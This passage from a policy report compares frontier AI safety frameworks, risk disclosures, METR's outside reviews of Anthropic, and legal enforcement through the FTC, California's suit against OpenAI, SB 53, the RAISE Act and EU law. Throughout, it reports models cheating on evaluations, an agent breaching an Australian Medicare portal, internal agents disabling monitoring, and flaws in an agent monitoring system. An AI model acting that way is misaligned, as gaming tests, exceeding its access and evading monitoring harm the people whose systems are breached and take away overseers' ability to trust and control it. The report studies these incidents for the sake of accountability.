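Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a different argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. On this view, softer wording is more honest than a promise that only sounds binding.

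These arguments for vagueness are strongest for "significant" and "adequate", because nobody yet knows how to turn a test score into a reliable estimate of harm. They do little to justify leaving "deployment" or "external" vague, because a company can decide today whether use by its own staff counts as deployment and how much of an external auditor's income may come from AI developers.

Flexible tests also don't require flexible thresholds. A company could fix the level of danger in its policy, adopt better tests as they become available, and explain each decision using the same threshold. Some complaints about rigid definitions may have no more basis than Amazon's complaint about the limits of P3P's format.

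### Grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from established risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Omissions are easy to see because every company is graded on the same criteria. But the researchers had to choose the weights, and they graded only what the frameworks commit companies to do.

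The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies more broadly. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories, partly because its framework is comparatively well established. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and used more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades.

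Reading one document closely can reveal details that a grade leaves out. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, welcomes the stronger security standard and the additional capability levels that Google will track. But it finds the new governance section thin, and concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

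None of these assessments places the companies' thresholds on a common scale. A framework could score well for a clear threshold even if that threshold were dangerously high.

### Attempts at shared definitions

The Frontier Model Forum, which includes four of the five developers compared here, has tried to bring the frameworks closer together. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) reports growing agreement that frameworks should cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), also from the Forum, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biology. That consensus still leaves plenty of room for interpretation, because members' frameworks use "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially" without a shared way to measure any of them.

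*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, compares the policies of 12 companies in detail and describes what they share, including the use of capability thresholds. METR (2025) also published a free template that companies can adapt, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. The comparison shows that the frameworks have a similar structure, but a company using the template can still set its own threshold.

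Standards bodies have so far contributed more on process than on thresholds. xAI cites a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Both help an organisation run a risk programme, but neither specifies how much help with a weapon is too much.

Law may be doing more to standardise the vocabulary. xAI borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and METR based its template mainly on the same code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on identifying, analysing and accepting "systemic risk", the term from European law. Anthropic's voluntary policy, however, uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company covers the definition from California's AI safety law, SB 53, in separate documents. The same phrase can therefore mean different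 things in a company's voluntary policy and its legal documents.

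## Can AI risk disclosures be made comparable and checked?

Shared definitions would help only if companies also reported their findings in a form that outsiders could compare and check. A common format can make AI risk disclosures easier to compare, especially if it standardizes how companies describe their tests and leaves them free to explain the results. To check whether the disclosures are true, outsiders would still need access to the models, the internal data or the staff, and companies still control most of it.

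### What developers publish now

The leading developers publish three main kinds of risk disclosure. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, weaknesses and safeguards. A risk report covers a company's models over several months, sometimes including unreleased ones. An incident report describes a case in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised. Companies largely choose their own headings, tests and level of detail for all three.

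Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is free text but carefully organised. Its part on misalignment sets out eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, and includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It is supported by four weaker sub-claims, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". This reasoning can be sound if the four pieces of evidence are fairly independent, and a patient reader can judge whether they are. A form that recorded only the conclusion would omit the information needed to judge this.

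In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admitted he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to. But 186 pages of argument are hard to compare with another company's system card.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the index added new indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle because, according to the researchers, they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from leading. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score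 well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

AI disclosures also seem hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels. Many of the 100 cards presumably came from small developers, so big companies' documentation may be more consistent than these figures suggest.

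### Three attempts at a common format

In 2023, the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the code's voluntary reporting scheme. OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the scheme's form, has 39 lettered questions. Only one, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, has a marked yes-or-no answer.

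Some of the free-text boxes combine several questions. One covers whether a company uses risk metrics, whether a wide range of people can report flaws to it, and whether it rewards them for doing so. Another covers all of a company's security practices, including whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. The study of the 2023 White House promises scored that programme as a separate yes-or-no indicator, which is much easier to compare.

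The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Amazon's report was 23 pages long and Hitachi's was 18, while ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, submitted 10 pages. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found that this flexibility let very different organisations take part but made their reports harder to compare.

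The OECD launched a second version in May (OECD, 2026). Its form is simpler and more structured, with different questions for organisations that develop models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, a preparatory school and the Paris public transport operator. A form that suits all of these is unlikely to contain the detailed questions needed to compare leading developers. Anthropic and Google, which had committed to the first version, were not on the launch list, though they could still join.

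The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a model documentation form. On the form, developers tick boxes for the kinds of input a model accepts and describe its design in their own words. Each item has a label showing who may receive it: the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system, such as its models and datasets. It is the closest of the three formats to P3P, because a customer's software could read it and reject a product automatically. SPDX 3.0, a standard format for listing software components, includes fields for AI.

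| Format | Fixed answers | Free text | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | None shared by all companies | Nearly everything | Customers, researchers, journalists |
| OECD form, first version | One yes-or-no question | The other 38 answers | The public and OECD analysts |
| EU form | Types of input, size ranges, dates | Design and training | Authorities, on request, and companies using the model |
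| SPDX 3.0 | Risk level; yes, no or "no assertion" for some practices | Limitations, details of training | Customers' software and security staff |

Using one of these formats does not verify what an organisation discloses. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that OECD staff check whether an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information, but someone else would usually have to discover the inaccuracy first, as with TRUSTe's privacy seals.

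### Boxes or prose?

P3P's fixed vocabulary let researchers test thousands of policies by computer, but it also let companies blame the format when they failed to describe their practices. Free text removes that excuse but makes automatic comparison much harder. AI companies face the same trade-off and have raised some of the same complaints. Organisations that tested the OECD's form in 2024 wanted fewer repeated questions and clearer explanations of key terms, according to Digital Policy Alert. They also worried about the confidentiality of their answers.

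A fixed set of risk levels can hide real changes. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". SPDX has only four levels (serious, high, medium and low), so both ratings would be recorded as "low" and a customer's software would not detect the change. A fifth level would solve that case, but companies would still disagree about where "low" ends.

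In P3P, leaving out a code amounted to denying the practice. SPDX improves on this with "no assertion", which lets a developer decline to answer without implying a denial. A company could overuse this option, but customers would at least see how often it did.

The best compromise is probably to use standard fields for the facts about how a company ran a test and prose for its judgement of the risk. This is an inference from the P3P record, and no existing format quite does it. Companies can argue for years about what counts as a "significant" risk, but they would struggle to claim that a standard field is too crude to record how many attempts a model had.

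### One cyber test, reported three ways

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs hacking tests in which a model must exploit security flaws in a simulated environment to find hidden pieces of text, called flags. Suppose two developers each run 100 such tasks. The numbers below are invented.

| Form of report | Developer A | Developer B | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tick | Tested for cyber risk | Tested for cyber risk | The models are alike |
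| A score | 40 of 100 solved | 55 of 100 solved | B's model is more dangerous |
| A score with method and access | One attempt per task; the model refused 25 tasks; A's own staff ran the test | Ten attempts per task; refusals switched off; 10 tasks solved by cheating; an outside evaluator read the full records | A's model may be more capable, and A's score is less reliable |

A's model solved 40 of the 75 tasks it attempted, or 53%, with one try at each. B's model solved 45 of 100 without cheating, with ten tries at each. The bare scores wrongly put B's model ahead, though the comparison is still rough because the 25 tasks that A's model refused may have been the hardest.

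AI models cheat on evaluations often enough to matter. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study did so, including GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that cheating may make a model appear to have a skill it lacks. In a hacking test, an evaluator could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real skill as cheating, because a model that breaks the test environment may be showing the ability the evaluator should worry about. A good report would therefore give the number of cheats separately. That number depends on how the evaluator looks for cheating, and NIST warns that its own detection tool may miss some cases.

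The report should also describe the evaluator's access, so that readers can decide how much weight the assessment deserves. METR (2026) disclosed that its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran its own tests on the model over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

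Outsiders can check some claims about a released model without the developer's help. In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with results on how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

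Unlike system cards, these figures are comparable because one organisation ran the same scenarios on every model. The gap between Google's two models shows why a disclosure about a company's general practices can mislead someone choosing a particular product. But 25 scenarios cover a small part of what agents do, and a model might behave better if it recognises a test. The tracker is the nearest AI equivalent of the automated checks that exposed false P3P policies, except that it tests what models do instead of what companies write about them.

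Tests of this kind are more limited for AI than for websites. Researchers could visit any site they liked, but a company may use an unreleased model internally for months before outsiders can try it. Outsiders can check claims about such a model only if the company gives them access.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best record so far of what an evaluator can learn from inside a company. METR (2026) first reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, focusing on its conclusion that models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. Most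 readers could not have spotted the miscount because the survey was not public.

Later reviews gave METR different amounts of access.

| Review in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, on Mythos 5.1 | Company data, an interview and its own brief tests | It could edit the summary | METR approved the final version |
| October, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | It could redact the review or veto publication | It removed nothing but prompted minor changes |
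| November, on the pace of research | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | It could redact anything not already public | It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they had not changed any of their conclusions before publication.

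For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied figures on training, computing power and unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

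METR disagreed with Anthropic most clearly over the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

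The public wording was defensible if Anthropic believed its central estimate, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But readers learned only which side of the line Anthropic thought it was on, because the wording left out how little separated it from the line. That detail was the most important one, since doubling the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

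METR has weaknesses as a checker. It takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic gave it free computing credits for this one. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

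### Why companies hold back detail

Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of progress in training methods, and details of Anthropic's forecasts and of what might slow its research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought the details had commercial value and that rivals could have used them to speed up their own research.

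If the danger is that AI research is moving too quickly, publishing the methods behind the fastest progress could make things worse, so there is a good safety reason to redact them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to any particular one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

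METR's agreement with Anthropic made the redactions less damaging by letting METR disclose that they existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing. Heavy redaction is not inevitable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The report's subject may have been less commercially sensitive than the speed of research.

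Other reasons for secrecy justify keeping particular details from the public, but not from everyone. A full account of a security flaw could help attackers, and publishing a test can spoil it. The EU form already has different readers for different items. A risk report could similarly have a public summary and a fuller version for readers who can keep it confidential. METR's access to Anthropic's private report was an informal arrangement of this kind.

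### The staff who talk to evaluators

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, matters for disclosure because outside evaluators depend on employees to explain the data and point out what is missing.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three employees for a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak, one of the three, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about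 safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly right. A company that gives evaluators access to secrets needs rules about who may tell them what, and an employee could break those rules while trying to help with a safety assessment. Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, other employees who think a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out.

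METR has also had useful access to OpenAI. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Three months late

A true and detailed disclosure can still come too late to be much use. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The magazine Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

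The delay was not unusual. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Some delay can be innocent, because a company may discover what an agent did only when it searches old records, and it may need time to work out whom to tell. But the owner of a breached system needs to know quickly, to close the gap and find out whether anyone else has used it. The company should therefore warn the owner privately, without waiting for the full investigation that may precede a public report.

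System cards and risk reports can be late too. Anthropic's August report covered February to July, so staff could have used a model for six months before the public read about its risks. A common format could make such delays visible, though it would not force companies to publish sooner. Every incident report could give the dates when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the people affected.

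## Who can enforce an AI company's safety promise?

Generally, nobody can sue an AI company just for breaking a voluntary safety promise to the public. But a regulator can act if the promise misled consumers, and shareholders can sue if it misled them. California also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union imposes its own duties. These powers are mostly untested on AI safety. The FTC is investigating several AI companies and California has sued OpenAI, but neither is known to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

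### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a deception case has three elements:

1. The company said, did or left out something that was likely to mislead.
2. Consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would have taken it that way.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people chose to buy or do.

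The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. The people who sued Amazon over P3P had a harder task, and their first complaint failed largely because they alleged no harm.

The table applies the test to two invented statements.

| Question | "We test every model before release" | "We take safety seriously" |
|---|---|---|
| Could the FTC prove it false? | Yes, by finding a model that the company released untested | Hardly, because it describes an attitude |
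| How would a reasonable customer take it? | As a claim that safety tests come before public access | As ordinary self-praise |
| Would it affect a purchase? | Probably, especially for a business that lets the model into its systems | Probably not by itself |
| Strength of the case | Good, if the facts support it | Weak |

Even the precise statement can be disputed. A company that ran one quick test on each model could say the statement was literally true. The FTC could reply that it judges the overall impression a statement gives, and that customers would expect tests capable of finding serious problems. The company could also dispute what counts as a "release". Google, for example, called its first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental.

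Lawyers call vague statements like this "puffery". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar statement, "We take misalignment seriously", when California sued the company in November. The spokesperson also listed specific steps that a regulator could check, such as publishing independent reports.

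The FTC seems willing to act on what a company implies as well as what it says. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) argued that AI companies could deceive consumers by secretly distorting their systems' answers for ideological ends, given the "explicit and implicit representations" about what the systems are good for. The same reasoning could cover an implied claim that a company has tested its product properly, though the proposal isn't about safety testing.

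Promises about the future are harder to enforce. A company that says "We will test our models" hasn't made a false statement merely because it later fails to test them. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after stopping the tests. A company that announces a weaker policy before acting on it faces much less legal risk.

That defence has limits. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for applying a looser privacy policy to data that customers had given it under the old terms. The public usually gives a company nothing comparable in exchange for an AI safety framework, so this precedent would probably not stop a company from weakening one.

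### Why Google paid over Safari but not over P3P

In 2012 Google was getting past the cookie filters of two browsers. It sent Internet Explorer the sentence "This is not a P3P policy!" instead of a real policy. Apple's Safari blocked most third-party cookies but allowed them if the user had submitted a form to the third party. Google's code submitted an invisible form, which let it set one cookie and then others from the same advertising domain.

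Google had told Safari users on a help page that the browser's default settings had the same effect as opting out of Google's advertising cookie. The FTC alleged that this was false, and in August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting liability. The penalty was then the largest the FTC had obtained for violating one of its orders. The FTC took no known action over the P3P sentence, or over anyone else's false P3P policy.

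The Safari statement was easier for the FTC to challenge, partly because it was written in plain English for users and concerned exactly what Google then did. To challenge the P3P sentence, the FTC would have had to argue that a message to a browser misled the browser's user, even though the message contained a disclaimer. Cranor thought that argument was right.

Google was also under an FTC order from October 2011, which settled an earlier case over its social network, Buzz, and barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5. It obtains an order against further deception and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Most of the sites with false P3P policies were under no such order, so suing them would have taken a lot of work and brought in no fine.

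Google's clear statement to users probably explains why the FTC chose the Safari case. The order alone doesn't explain that choice, because it also covered what Google sent to Internet Explorer, but it does explain why Google had to pay.

The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an advertising trade association. Google had joined voluntarily, but the 2011 order barred it from making false claims about following such programmes. An AI company that claims to follow the Accord could face similar enforcement if the claim is false, although this is an inference and no regulator is known to have brought such a case.

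The penalty equaled about four hours of Google's 2012 revenue. An AI company with no relevant order against it might pay even less for a first offence. Google and Meta are under FTC orders, but those concern privacy and probably don't cover promises about dangerous capabilities.

### What the FTC has asked AI companies for

On 30 September 2026, the day after companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents.

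Much of what the public knows about the investigation comes from unnamed sources in press reports. The table separates their accounts from what the agency has confirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed by the FTC | Other press reports |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | An investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers | It covers the whole industry and includes METR |
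| 14–15 October | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations | Each is over 50 pages long and asks about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies |
| 26 October | Demands for testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed companies | None of substance |

Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who described the investigation as industry-wide. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it included METR. A spokesperson confirmed the October subpoenas but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A person who spoke to Curi for *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) described what the subpoenas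 contained. The latest confirmed step is the demand for testimony, reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors.

If the unnamed source is right, the request for marketing materials matters because the FTC needs a company's statements to customers to show that it deceived them. An account of an incident can show that a safeguard failed. With both, the agency could compare what the company promised with what its staff knew. The FTC can also ask a court to enforce its demands, whereas METR could not force Anthropic to hand over data.

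An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and no FTC charges are publicly known. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that set the Accord's deadlines. He may learn quickly if a company misses a deadline, but he is also investigating companies whose cooperation the group needs. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. An investigation that singled out a company for political reasons would do little to make the others keep their promises.

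### California's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and California's has moved faster than the FTC. Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

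The suit grew out of the Hugging Face hack but covers more than that incident. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

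Bonta has two main arguments, and only one depends on OpenAI's promises. He calls OpenAI a public nuisance because its conduct could endanger infrastructure and the public, an argument he could also make against a company that had promised nothing. He also calls its promises about safety and security deceptive. To win on this second argument, he will probably have to identify particular statements and show that they were false. Evidence that models cheated on tasks or deceived their monitors doesn't by itself show that a statement was false, because a company can describe its safeguards truthfully and still have them fail.

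California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state can seek them without an earlier order. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the maximum penalty for 100,000 customers would be $250 million, though the court could choose a much lower figure.

The case could lead other companies to publish less if voluntary reports mainly supply evidence for lawsuits. Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its internal agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using a company's admissions against it is normal and often necessary. A legal duty to report makes it harder for companies to respond by keeping quiet.

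Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's attorney general, for example, accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Those cases may be easier to prove than one about a possible catastrophe, because they involve identifiable people who say ChatGPT hurt them.

### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals more directly with safety frameworks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely follows it. The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties, and its code of practice gives developers one way to meet them.

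| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, defined much as in California | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of training data; under the code, also summaries of safety documents where necessary |
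| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they signed the code's safety chapter; others must meet the Act's duties in another way |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
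| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026; no known penalty | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025 and fines possible since August 2026; no known fine |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The developer must also send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

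In the payoff model, the law removes the option of abstaining. A website could ignore Do Not Track and promise nothing, but a large AI developer in California has to publish a framework. It can still promise very little, because the law leaves the thresholds and most of the safeguards to the developer. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law doesn't seem to forbid OpenAI's clause about rivals or Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

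The Hugging Face hack exposed another gap. California officials said it did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition covers only these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
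- a catastrophic risk materialises, which by definition means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

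An agent that breaks into another company and steals credentials, but hurts nobody, can fall outside all four categories. OpenAI later discovered that internal agents had disabled monitoring, which might fit the last category, depending on whether the agents used deception and how much they increased the risk. If a company reported such a case, the public might not find out, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027.

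Legislators narrowed the bill before it passed. Their changes included covering some kinds of incident only when they cause actual harm, adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it, made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

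The remaining penalty, set out in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), is low for companies of this size. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose a release is worth $5 million a day and proper testing would delay it by two weeks. Skipping the tests gains the company $70 million, while a 40% chance of the maximum fine for one violation gives an expected penalty of $400,000. A prosecutor might allege many violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but the fine by itself would rarely change the decision.

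New York's law was originally stronger but moved towards California's. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the cap on penalties as $1 million, although the governor's office had earlier announced up to $3 million for repeat violations. The biggest difference between the two laws may be the regulator. The law firm Davis Polk describes a dedicated office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also be able to write rules. The office could develop technical knowledge, as CalPrivacy did for online tracking.

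The European penalties are much larger. A company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion can be fined 3% of it, or $600 million, which is 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation. The code also calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is hurt. It is less clear how that applies to a model still being tested outside Europe. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but refusing doesn't exempt a company from the Act.

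### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic's share sale in November gave investors strong legal rights to challenge false safety statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a materially false statement in the document that registered them for sale. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. To sue over later statements under Rule 10b-5, they generally have to show that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also bring cases.

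The SEC's case against Boeing is a good precedent. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Boeing had assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, while it knew of a problem with the flight control software. It neither admitted nor denied the charges.

A shareholder claim can be far larger than a fine under SB 53. Suppose a company states that it runs a certain safety test on every model, then sells 100 million shares at $80. It later admits that it skipped the test, and the price falls to $70. Buyers could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion. The company could reduce that amount by showing that the price fell for other reasons. A vague statement about caring for safety would probably count as puffery here too.

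Securities law is limited as a safety measure because it protects people who lose money on shares. If a company breaks a promise and its share price rises because a profitable model came out sooner, shareholders have little to sue over. Companies can also protect themselves by warning of a risk instead of reducing it. Curi reported that Anthropic told investors the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. If that happens, investors who lose money will find it hard to claim that the company hid the risk.

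Even so, the pressure to be accurate can lead a company to disclose details that a voluntary report would leave vague. Anthropic changed its statements about its threshold for AI-accelerated research in successive filings for the share sale. It may have kept correcting them partly because it feared liability, although it has not said so.

### Washington against the states

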